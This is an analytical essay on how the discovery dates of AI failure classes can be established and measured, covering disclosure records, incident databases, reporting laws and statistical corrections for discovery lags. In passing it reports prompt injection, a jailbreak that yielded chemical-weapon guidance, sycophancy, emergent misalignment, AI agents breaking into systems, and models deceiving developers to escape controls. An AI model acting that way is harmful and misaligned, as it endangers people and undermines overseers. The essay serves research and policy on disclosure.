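All these counts depend on deciding which reports describe the same flaw. For software this is usually possible, because a bug sits in identifiable code. Records may be poor, as OpenSSL's were, and Ozment warned that Microsoft might have merged two different flaws into one entry. But someone with access to the code can normally check by comparing the lines that two reports concern, or by fixing the flaw in one report and testing whether the attack in the other still works.

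An AI failure class has no such location, so someone has to judge whether two findings are the same failure. One team might list "agrees with users' mistakes" and "praises bad plans" as two failures, while another lists only "sycophancy". The lists could have no matches, one or two, depending on how broadly the class is defined. In the chatbot example, without any further testing, a stricter reader who accepted only three of the six matches would double the estimate to 100, and a more generous one who found ten would reduce it to 30.

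Fixing the model is also a poor way to check whether two failures are the same, because retraining changes a huge number of parameters at once. It can suppress two unrelated failures together, or remove one form of a failure and leave another. Experiments can help, as when Betley's team compared its insecure-code models with jailbroken ones, but the researchers and their referees still had to decide for themselves how large a difference makes two classes.

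## Which records can fix a date, and who keeps them

Two finders who agree that they found the same failure must each still show when they found it. Most records can only prove that something existed by a certain date. A post dated 3 July shows that its author knew of a failure by then, but she may have known for a year. A date from a platform with no stake in the dispute is more reliable than one on a claimant's own website, such as the date on Preamble's redated page about prompt injection.

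| Record | What it dates best | Who controls it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-media post | Public report, sometimes naming | The platform, though the author can delete the post | Deleted posts and closed accounts |
| Forum thread | Observation by users | The forum's owner, sometimes the company that users are complaining about | The owner closes the forum, as Microsoft did with the one that held the Sydney thread |
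| Web archive | Latest possible date of a public report | The archive | Nobody saved the page, or the copies are months apart |
| Preprint version history | Paper | The preprint server | Authors post years late, or add the claim only in a later version |
| System card | Latest possible date of the developer's recognition | The developer | The developer chooses what to include and may revise the text |
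| Internal log | Occurrence | The developer | Deletion or tampering; a log rarely shows what anyone understood |
| Email | Private report | Sender and recipient | Either side can forge a copy or publish only the helpful messages |
| Court filing | Publication of an allegation; attached documents can date private knowledge | The court | Each side selects its documents, and judges seal some |

Records of the same kind can together set the earliest and latest possible dates for a change. If an archived copy from January lacks a sentence and the copy from March has it, someone added the sentence in between.

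An original email file can also be better evidence than a copy of its text, because many mail servers sign outgoing messages cryptographically under a standard called DKIM. The signature covers the text and usually the date, so anyone with the original file and the server's public key from that time can check for changes. If Preamble kept the original email of OpenAI's acknowledgement of 3 May 2022, and the old key is still available, an outsider may be able to confirm the date without OpenAI's help.

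A confirmed date of receipt would still not show that anyone read the message. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) give an example in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a jailbreak (a technique for getting a model past its safeguards) that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. That response can show when he privately reported the problem, but not whether or when anyone at xAI recognized it.

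### Proving a date without revealing the finding

A finder who wants to keep a failure secret can still fix a date by publishing a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, usually written as 64 characters for SHA-256, a common choice. Moving one comma in the text produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find two texts that produce the same one.

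Suppose the retailer's tester wants to record on 20 May that chatbots confirm actions that have failed. She writes down her finding *m*, adds a long random string *r*, and calculates

*h* = *H*(*r*, *m*).

She posts only the hash *h*, somewhere that records the time and that she can't alter. In November she publishes the random string *r* and the text *m*. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and if the result is *h*, the text existed by 20 May. Without the random string, a rival who suspected the finding could hash likely sentences until one matched.

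Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676, when he published his law of the spring as an anagram and gave the solution two years later. An author can sometimes cheat with an anagram by rearranging its letters into a different sentence, but finding a second text that matches a hash is practically impossible.

The hash would not prove that the tester's finding was true, that she made it herself, that nobody had made it before, or that she had told the developer. If her text described one missing refund, the hash would date that observation but would not show that she had recognized the failure class. She also has to keep the exact file, because the hash will no longer match if a single character is lost.

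A dishonest finder could post hashes of a hundred different guesses and later reveal only the one that came true. The hash would be genuine, but it wouldn't be evidence of foresight. A numbered public register would prevent this if everyone had to reveal every entry by a set date and no one could register under several names. The survey on emergent misalignment could have used the same method to fix its questions and answers before publication.

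### What a date means in an incident database

Someone dating a failure may start with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI. It stores several dates that are easy to confuse. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes an incident, which is the event itself, from the reports about it. Each report has a publication date and the date an editor downloaded it. The incident has its own date, which should be when the event happened.

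When nobody knows the date an incident occurred, editors work down a list of substitutes: the first known harm in a continuing episode, the earliest event in a series, the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, the first public report, and finally the publication date of the article they started from. The list is reasonable, but it lets one column hold both occurrence dates and public report dates. Editors can explain their choice in a note, but anyone who downloads only the dates won't see it.

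When an editor uses the date of the first report as the incident date, subtracting one from the other gives a disclosure delay of zero, however long the failure stayed hidden.

The database also normally excludes attack demonstrations that harm nobody and errors confined to testing, so Goodside's translation request and Betley's insecure-code models would not normally count as incidents. Editors can file such material as an "issue", a hazard without a qualifying event, but the incident list is a poor source for dating the first recognition of a failure class.

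MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers some of what the Incident Database leaves out. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) explains that its case studies include realistic exercises by testers as well as real attacks. For an exercise, the incident is the test itself. In the ATLAS data file, each case has an incident date and a separate field for the date's precision (year, month or day). A case known only to the year can carry the date 1 January, which a reader who ignores the second field could mistake for the actual day.

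The Incident Database relies heavily on news reports and public submissions, so press coverage affects which events it includes. For example, editors had no public report of Google's May break-ins to enter until September 2026. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty about causes, harm and technical details is unavoidable.

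### When companies say they will accept reports

A company's disclosure policy tells outsiders which flaws they may report and how. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the policies of 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market-research firm. Of these vendors, 36% had no public channel for reports, and only 18% (48 vendors) mentioned AI flaws. The researchers dated 205 changes to AI-related clauses between 2018 and 2025, using web archives and the change logs of bug-reporting platforms.

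They then compared these changes with 320 public incidents involving the same vendors and with papers from four security conferences (260 papers according to the abstract, 359 according to the method section). Vendors were generally the last to address a problem. In 2006, academics were asking whether machine learning could be secure, and public reports of incidents date from 2012. The earliest policy to mention AI is Tripadvisor's, from December 2018, and it excluded the company's AI product. Researchers published the first model extraction attack, which copies a model by querying it, in 2016. In 2023, Google and Microsoft became the first vendors to state that they would accept reports of this kind of attack.

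The order is believable, but policy dates show when companies were willing to put something in writing, so the exact gaps between them don't measure how long vendors took to learn of a failure. A company may accept reports about AI flaws under general terms, as the coding-tool maker Cursor did when it fixed a prompt injection flaw that its policy never mentioned. Piao and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they could not see private programmes or internal testing.

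One of the study's dates suggests that archive searches can mislead. The study reports that Asana, which makes project-management software, accepted "prompt injection" reports in 2020, giving March in one passage and June in another. The earliest known use of that name is the tweet of 13 May 2022, so if either date is right, the name is about two years older than previously known. I suspect that a date from an old version of Asana's page became attached to later wording, but only the archived copy could settle it. The study also uses the March date as evidence that vendors reacted faster to prompt injection than to model extraction, so an error would weaken that comparison.

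Vendors' reporting policies also affect which records exist. Of the vendors that took a position, ten accepted prompt injection reports and four refused them. For jailbreaks, three accepted reports and eight refused, and for hallucination, one accepted and six refused. A finder whose report falls outside the policy may post it on social media or drop it, so security flaws probably leave better-dated private records than false statements do.

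### Proposals for a common report

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed a public register of AI flaws modelled on CVE, the numbered list of known software vulnerabilities. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, and want an independent panel to settle disputes about what qualifies. The panel's dated decision would be useful evidence that a flaw had been recognised, because neither the finder nor the developer would have made it. But the decision would often come late, since the panel would meet only after someone reported the flaw.

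Cattell and colleagues also explain why evidence has to be saved early. Users of a hosted model often can't tell which version they are using, and once the developer has fixed a problem, outsiders can't reproduce it. With conventional software, an investigator can often install the old version and try again.

In a more recent proposal, *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems, consulted 49 experts, and built a working demonstration of a form that can send one report to several developers, databases and security bodies. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released the form in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* on 1 July 2026, when only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. One recipient is the CERT Coordination Center, which can issue CVE numbers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical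 Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

The timestamp that FLARE-AI requires may not be the date a flaw was discovered. The sample report in the paper describes extracting part of two OpenAI models, an attack that Carlini and colleagues had published in March 2024. The only exact date it shows is the report's creation date, 18 September 2025. Anyone who took this for the discovery date would be off by eighteen months. The survey uses a single category for the date when an issue "was discovered or occurred", although the two events can be months apart.

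The system also keeps no central copy of reports. This protects reporters and gives attackers less to steal, but it leaves the dated record with whichever recipients choose to keep it. A better form for dating would have a separate field for each event that can count as the discovery, with the evidence for it. Most of these fields could be optional, since Longpre and colleagues found that long forms put reporters off.

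Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would receive a report, notify every affected developer at once, allow a limited time for a fix, and then help the finder publish with credit. If it published the date of each step, outsiders could see for the first time how long such reports stay private.

### Reporting duties in law

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring some reports. The EU has one reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reports on the general-purpose models.

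| Law | Trigger | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Discovery by the developer | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, the police or another authority | In force since January 2026 |
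| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | The developer's knowledge or reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread cases | Awareness of the incident | National market surveillance authority | Depends on high-risk rules that the EU has postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
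| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Similar harms, and under the code also serious security breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Under the code, awareness that the model was involved | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty in force since August 2025; the code is voluntary |

The starting point of the clock is easy to misreport. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 says that developers must report within 15 days "of the incident", whereas the Act counts from its discovery. For the break-in by OpenAI's agent at the Medicare portal, which OpenAI noticed nearly eight weeks later, the first rule would have made any report late before anyone could write it. (Whether that break-in met the Act's definition is another matter.)

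When a reporting deadline runs from discovery, a regulator has a reason to ask when the developer learned of the incident. But according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a Californian report needs to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Without the discovery date, the state can work out how long after the incident the report arrived, but it cannot tell from the report alone whether the developer met the deadline.

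CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain the incident reports through a public records request. Legislators and the governor can see them, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* says these will be anonymised. A summary without names and exact dates can show that incidents happened, but not who found a failure first.

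These duties all concern serious events, but most failure classes begin with smaller ones. California's threshold for a catastrophic risk is fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. None of the four duties would have required a report of Goodside's translation, Sydney's insults or the answers of Betley's insecure-code models. The attack on Hugging Face is less clear, because lawyers could argue over whether the agents' conduct counted as deceiving their developer.

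SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. It excepts deception during a test designed to provoke it, which is sensible because such tests exist to find the problem and developers may run thousands. But a developer could therefore be the first to recognise a new form of deception, in the kind of test most likely to reveal it, and have no duty to report it as an incident. The Incident Database would normally leave it out too. Unless the developer described it in a system card or a paper, the only dated record might be a few messages in its own files.

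### The case against publishing everything

Requiring developers and testers to publish each finding immediately would be reckless for some failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a criminal could use a published jailbreak to obtain weapons information before the developer fixes it. Longpre and colleagues add that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Full records can also contain users' private conversations or a company's trade secrets.

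These are good reasons to delay publication, but they don't justify permanent silence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for biological and chemical jailbreaks have confidentiality agreements that forbid a finder to publish without consent, and Anthropic's agreement covers even problems it has already resolved. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to these agreements. They would keep harmful prompts and outputs secret but let the finder describe the work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed.

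The embargo's fixed length matters because some AI failures are never completely repaired. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning flaws are often incomplete and can make the system perform worse. An embargo that ends "when the developer has fixed the problem" could therefore last forever. Ending it on a set date, with a right to ask an independent body for an extension, would better protect the record.

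For the most dangerous findings, the finder could deposit the full record with an independent body and publish only a hash of the record and a date for reviewing whether to open it. The record should include the transcripts and the model version, since it may not be possible to reproduce the failure later. The body would have to protect the contents, but anyone could later use the hash to check that they hadn't been changed.

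Sealing records would do little to ease developers' fear of being sued, because a court may be able to order a sealed record opened. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that a record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Legislators could require developers to log new failure classes found in testing, and could limit how plaintiffs may use the entries. The log would give future investigators better dates, but the limits could make it harder for people harmed by a product to prove what its maker knew.

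## What the cases imply for estimates of discovery lags

A claim that AI failures usually surface within days, or only after years, must be based on cases whose dates measure the same thing. The table gives the dates the evidence supports for the six main cases. A semicolon in an entry separates a broad reading of the failure from a narrower one.

| Case | Earliest defensible date | Public report | First to observe | First to publish | First to name | Main source of doubt |
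|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 3 May 2022 | 5–11 September 2022 | Preamble's staff | Branch and colleagues, or Goodside | @himbodhisattva | The May emails come only from Preamble |
| Adversarial examples (any evasion; invisible changes to images) | 2004; 2013, possibly 2012 | 2004; 21 December 2013 | Spammers; Szegedy's group | Dalvi and colleagues; Szegedy's group | Szegedy's group | The definition |
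| Sydney's hostility | 23 November 2022 | The same day, though few noticed before 20 February 2023 | Deepa Gupta, a user | Gupta | Nobody | Whether Gupta's chatbot used the model launched in February |
| Sycophancy (in language models; in GPT-4o's April 2025 update) | December 2022; just before 24 April 2025 | December 2022; 25–27 April 2025 | Perez's group; OpenAI's testers | Perez's group; users | Cotra | What the testers understood |
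| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | February 2025 | Betley's team | Betley's team | Betley's team | How far it differs from older fine-tuning attacks |
| Break-ins by agents | 20 July 2026 (first known instance: April) | 21 July 2026 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face for the attack, OpenAI for its source | Nobody | Logs that companies have not searched or published |

In four of the cases, someone had private evidence before the public report. Outsiders know of it only because a company chose to publish its files, a researcher mentioned an old email, or employees talked to a newspaper. Gupta's complaint was public all along. Emergent misalignment is the only case in which the same finder comes first under every rule.

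The date of first discovery depends on different things in different cases. For adversarial examples, it varies by about nine years depending on the definition, and for prompt injection, it varies by four months depending on whether one believes Preamble's emails. The first observers include a start-up, spammers, a customer and the victim of an attack, so the table doesn't support the idea of a typical finder.

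### Subtracting one choice from another

The discovery lag is

*L* = *D* − *R*,

where *D* is the date of discovery and *R* the date of release. *D* can be any of the events that people call discovery. *R* has nearly as many candidates, because a developer may test a system with a few customers, open a waiting list, launch it to everybody and then replace the model behind it.

The estimated discovery lag for prompt injection depends on which release date is used. OpenAI (2020) announced its API, which let outside programmers use GPT-3, on 11 June 2020. The API was in private beta, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* described the company as "drip-feeding" the software to selected people, so most programmers got access after June.

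Preamble says it found the failure in a newer model it calls Davinci-002. OpenAI's announcement of new editing features lists text-davinci-002 among its latest versions of GPT-3, and a forum post, *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, dates that announcement to 15 March 2022. The name is easy to misread because OpenAI released a different model called davinci-002 in August 2023. Anyone who used that release date would conclude that Preamble had found the failure 476 days before the model came out.

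| Release | To the private report, 3 May 2022 | To the paper's submission, 5 September 2022 | To Goodside's post, 11 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's API, 11 June 2020 | 691 days | 816 days | 822 days |
| text-davinci-002, 15 March 2022 | 49 days | 174 days | 180 days |

The longest lag in the table is nearly seventeen times the shortest, even though every figure is correct. The bottom row shows how soon people found the failure in the model Preamble tested. How long the class went unfound after it became possible depends on which model was the first to have the failure. Selvi argues that any model taking its task from a prompt is vulnerable, which would date the first vulnerable model to 2020. If only instruction-following models are vulnerable, as McHugh argues, the first dates to January 2022, and the private report came 92 to 122 days later, depending on the day in January.

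Calendar days are also a crude unit, because a few hundred people using a model for a month have far fewer chances to find a failure than millions do. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divided driverless car accidents by the miles driven. The equivalent for a chatbot would be the number of conversations before the first discovery, but outsiders rarely know how many conversations take place, as *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out.

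### When the lag is negative

Gupta complained about Sydney on 23 November 2022, and Microsoft presented the chatbot on 7 February 2023, so *L* = −76 days. A negative lag means someone found the failure before the date chosen as the release. Gupta could find it because Microsoft was already testing a chatbot in India. Microsoft says those tests began in late 2020, and counting from then gives a lag of about two years.

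Someone who didn't know about the forum thread would get a third estimate, because the argument about the *Avatar* film appeared on Twitter on 13 February, six days after the launch event.

Developers test products to find failures before launch, which gives a negative lag, though an early discovery helps only if someone acts on it. Analysts should keep these negative values, because dropping them or rounding them up to zero removes the successes of testing from the data and makes testing look less effective than it is. Many are already missing, since a failure that staff find and fix before launch rarely becomes public.

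Epidemiologists have the same problem with the time between one patient's first symptoms and those of the person they infect, which can be negative. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) recommends fitting such data with a distribution that allows values below zero. In software security, the company Mandiant reports that the average time to exploit a flaw has also turned negative, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models find software flaws. The review also cites another company, VulnCheck, which found that the share of flaws exploited by the day of disclosure was flat. These findings can both be right because one measures an average time and the other a share of flaws.

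The other cases are harder to fit to the formula. Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery one to three days after the April 2025 update, but about eleven months after the model's release. OpenAI's testers had doubts before the update, so their lag measured from it is negative. Betley's team published about nine months after GPT-4o's release, but ordinary users could not have found emergent misalignment, which appears only after further training. A fairer starting date would be the day OpenAI first let customers fine-tune the model.

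Adversarial examples have no meaningful release date, because they are a property of a whole family of methods. Most of the 2026 agents were being tested when they broke in, so the useful release date, *R*, would be the day a developer first let such an agent reach the internet. Without that date, we have only the delays already computed for the break-ins, which run from the event to the announcement. These are disclosure delays and should not be included in an average of discovery lags.

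### Dates as intervals

The evidence often gives only limits for a date. Preamble's own emails date its discovery of prompt injection to 3 May 2022, but the earliest independent evidence is the paper submitted on 5 September. A cautious entry for *D* is therefore the whole interval from 3 May to 5 September.

If *D* lies between *D*₁ and *D*₂, and *R* between *R*₁ and *R*₂, then the lag *L* lies between *D*₁ − *R*₂ and *D*₂ − *R*₁. For text-davinci-002, the lag is between 49 and 174 days counting from the announcement, or between 92 and 247 days counting from McHugh's starting point of January 2022.

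Giving both ends of such an interval, with the evidence for each, is more informative than giving its midpoint or any other single date. The midpoint here is in early July, and nothing suggests that Preamble discovered anything then. Statisticians call a date that is known only within limits interval-censored. The method that Charniga and colleagues recommend for such dates treats every day in the interval as equally likely, which they warn becomes a poor approximation when the interval is long. The assumption also fits this case poorly, because the private report was made on 3 May if the emails are genuine, and otherwise could have been made on almost any day before September.

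Even a company's account of its own actions can be off by a day. Preamble's page says the company declassified its emails on 22 September. In a comment under Schneier's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), stamped 23 September at 11:55 p.m., Jonathan Cefalu wrote that he was declassifying them "today". The comment links to the page and was dated by someone else's website, so it is outside evidence that a version of the page existed ten weeks before Selvi cited it.

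### What a list of known failures leaves out

Even if every date were exact, the average lag would be too short. The list includes only failures that someone has found, and the ones that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing.

RAND could correct for this in its study of secret software flaws because it had the full collection, including flaws that were still secret. Those flaws were right-censored, meaning that the researchers knew they existed and that nobody had published them yet. An AI failure usually enters the data only once somebody has discovered it. Charniga and colleagues call this right truncation and warn against confusing it with censoring, because truncated cases are missing from the data altogether. An analyst who doesn't know they exist can't count them as "not yet found."

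Recent systems suffer most. Suppose that lags follow an exponential distribution with a mean of *μ* = 12 months, so that each undiscovered failure has the same chance of turning up in any given month, however old it is. If people have watched a system for *T* months, the average lag among the failures they have found is

*μ* − *T* / (e^(*T*/*μ*) − 1).

| Months since release | Share of failures found | Average lag among those found |
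|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 2.8 months |
| 12 | 63% | 5.0 months |
| 24 | 86% | 8.2 months |
| 60 | 99% | 11.6 months |

Someone comparing a model released two years ago with one released six months ago would see the average discovery lag fall from 8.2 months to 2.8. People would seem to have become three times faster at finding failures, when nothing had changed. Slow record-keeping makes this worse. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched for cases of AI systems deceiving people, notes that reports can take months to enter an incident database. Some known failures of the newest systems are therefore missing.

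Growth in the number of systems has a similar effect. Suppose half of all failures take one month to find and half take two years, and developers release ten times as many systems this year as they did two years ago. For each slow discovery this year in an old system, there will be ten quick ones in new systems, so only one in eleven of this year's discoveries will be slow, although half of all failures are. To avoid this, Charniga and colleagues recommend grouping cases by their starting event and following them forward. For AI, that means grouping failures by the year the system was released. News reviews and incident lists tend to group them by the year of discovery instead.

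### Failures chosen for being famous

All six cases are in the table because people wrote about them. Five of the six involve OpenAI's models, probably more because OpenAI attracts attention than because its models fail more often. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with company filings and found that OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in its sample of SEC-registered firms except Alphabet. It warns that databases built on press coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

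Mengesha and colleagues add that these databases favour sudden, dramatic events over slow or widespread harms. In their own example, they searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and estimated two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase must come from three composite entries, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, so a company's decision to publish a figure can affect the count more than all the individual reports combined.

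The earliest report attached to an incident may not be the earliest that exists. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes a prolific contributor to the database who stops looking for reports when further ones add nothing new or time runs out, but it gives no statistics on how often earlier reports are missed.

It is hard to say whether famous cases make the average lag look longer or shorter. A failure gets attention if it hurts people after a company has ignored it for years, or if millions of users discover it on the first weekend, but a dull fault that testers find in the third week gets none. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, notes that reporting also changes over time, because growing public interest brings in more reports, while individual incidents may get less coverage once AI becomes routine. A comparison of lags between 2023 and 2026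 could reflect either effect.

### Corrections, and what they assume

The Kaplan-Meier method, which RAND used, can work for AI if the analyst starts from a complete list of releases. For a known failure class such as sycophancy, the analyst could list every model released since 2023 and record when someone first demonstrated the failure in each. Models in which nobody has found it yet would count as censored, and the method would use the time since their release.

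Estimating discovery lags across models assumes that the models which drop out of observation are no different from the rest. That is doubtful when developers withdraw models because they fail. OpenAI pulled the April 2025 update of GPT-4o within days because of its flattery, which ended the search for its other faults. The estimate also assumes that people keep looking for failures, and that a model with no reported failure may still have one. The result would be the time it takes to find a known failure in a new model. Testers are quicker when they know what to look for, so the result would be a poor guide to how long an unexpected class stays hidden.

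For unexpected classes, the only available correction is the one for truncation, which divides the probability of each observed lag by the probability that people would have found the failure in the time available. Statisticians developed such methods in the late 1980s for AIDS patients infected by blood transfusions, who entered the data only when they fell ill. Insurers have related gaps in their data when claims arrive late, and *Estimation for multistate models subject to reporting delays and incomplete event adjudication* (2023), which covers disability insurance, cites the AIDS papers.

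The correction requires assuming a shape for the distribution, and over a short period it is very sensitive to small changes in the observed average. In the example above, an average of 2.75 months after six months of observation implies a true mean of 12 months. If the observed average were 2.5 months, about a week less, the estimate would drop to 6 months. An average of 2.9 months would raise it to 30 months, and an average of 3 months or more would give no finite estimate. The discovery dates of most AI failures are uncertain by more than a week, so with only a handful of cases, six months of data can't distinguish a mean of half a year from one of several years.

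No formula corrects for the bias from studying famous cases, so the analyst has to either choose the systems before looking at what went wrong with them or limit the conclusion to the cases studied.

### Which way each error points

| Error | Discovery looks | Lag looks | Who gains credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing private knowledge | Too late | Too long | Usually outsiders |
| Relabelling older work in hindsight | Too early | Too short, or negative | Authors of older papers |
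| Using the date of the name or the paper | Usually too late | Too long | Whoever named it or wrote it up |
| Starting from the first model in a family, when only a later one has the failure | Unchanged | Too long | Unchanged |
| Watching a system only briefly | Unchanged for the failures found | Too short on average | Whoever finds the easy failures |

Several of these errors can affect the same estimate, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

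Private knowledge also includes warnings that nobody believed. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) imagines a developer in 2015 whose software flagged the code behind a serious flaw in log4j, a widely used logging program. Everyone would have called the warning a false alarm until the flaw became known years later. A dismissed warning about an AI model would likewise be recorded as a false alarm, so a search for confirmed findings would miss it.

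Claims about who finds most failures need the same scrutiny, because outsiders and developers may publish different shares of what they find. Suppose a public list has 100 failures, 80 found by outsiders and 20 by developers. If outsiders publish 80% of what they find, they found 100 in all. If developers publish only 10%, they found 200. Outsiders then made one third of the discoveries, although they account for four fifths of the public list. With this split, developers found more than outsiders only if outsiders publish at more than four times the developers' rate. Nobody has measured these publication rates for AI, so it is unclear whether the real gap is that large.

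Outsiders' discoveries can also be missing from the public record. Asana's reward programme has paid for 182 vulnerabilities and forbids finders to release information about any of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that all three companies paid for flaws in their AI agents, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. If such a company later announced a fix without saying who had prompted it, readers would credit its staff. The usual bias towards crediting outsiders can therefore reverse where reward programmes forbid disclosure.

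Shares can also shift because the population of finders changes. *SoK* reports that records of software flaws credited 3,987 distinct finders in 2025 and 10,326 in 2026, with 70% of the credits going to first-time finders. Only a few dozen organisations a quarter submit records that name an AI system as the finder, which may mean that many people are taking credit for discoveries their tools made. A rising share for outsiders would not show that developers had become worse at testing.

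In the six cases, who discovered the failure first depends on what counts as discovery, even before any of these corrections. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's testers were first if a private suspicion counts, and users were first if the discovery has to be public. Under either rule, six hand-picked cases can't support a percentage.

### The figures that exist

No published dataset appears to measure the time from release to discovery for a broad set of AI failure classes.

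Abraham and colleagues give a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 incidents with driverless cars, and a median of one day for deepfakes after 2021. Both figures measure the time from the event to the report, so they are disclosure delays. They also can't be compared with each other, since a few very late reports can raise a mean while barely changing the median. Some of the one-day delays may be artificial, because the database's editors use the date of the first report when they don't know when an incident happened.

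California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision, so the same researchers compared this official record with the incidents that reached the database. The monthly counts were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.123. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to only 0.199. (The paper gives the period as 85 months, but its dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74.) If press-based records track the frequency of car crashes this poorly, they are a weak basis for estimating how soon people discover subtler failures in chatbots.

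*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) comes closer, with a dataset that records a detection time in hours for each incident. Of its 50 incidents, 36 are real and 14 are synthetic composites. It classes 53% of the real ones as silent, meaning that they came to light only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The real cases come largely from court documents, regulatory filings and published post-mortems. A fault that an alarm caught within a minute would seldom lead to such documents, so the 53% probably overstates the share of failures that are silent.

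Bajaj's definitions add to the problem. The paper defines one class of failure as silent, but its abstract and main text disagree about which one. One of its leading examples, the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, dates from 1999 and would not count as AI under most definitions. The detection times also concern single incidents, so they could help a company decide how closely to monitor a product, but they don't show when anyone first understood a class of failure.

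Piao and colleagues claim that vendors responded faster to prompt injection than to older attacks, but this relies partly on dating a note on Asana's page to March 2020. That date is doubtful because the note itself is undated and OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-3's API in March 2020. In the note, Asana asks for cases where someone can "manipulate AI" to harm its security, which reads like a description of a much later product. Estimates of discovery lags should therefore leave this claim out.

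### Stating a lag

A claim about a discovery lag can be checked if it includes the following:

1. A one-sentence definition of the failure class, fixed before the search for early cases begins.
2. The system or capability, and which release starts the clock: a limited test, a waiting list, a general launch or a later model.
3. The event that counts as discovery, and the evidence accepted for it.
4. Both dates as intervals, with the holder of each record, and the resulting range for *L*, including any negative values.
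5. The private records that might exist but were not open to inspection, and the direction in which they would move the result.
6. For an average, how the cases were chosen, how long each system was under observation, and how many systems had no known failure. Cases should be grouped by release date.
7. For a claim about finders, the count under at least two rules, and what is known about how often each kind of finder publishes.

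For prompt injection, such a claim might read: "Preamble reported to OpenAI that text-davinci-002 obeyed instructions inside text it was meant to process. Preamble did this between 49 and 174 days after OpenAI announced the model on 15 March 2022. The lower figure relies on emails that only Preamble has published, and the upper one on a paper submitted on 5 September. An earlier private discovery would shorten the lag. This range comes from one well-known case and is not an estimate of how long such failures usually take to find."
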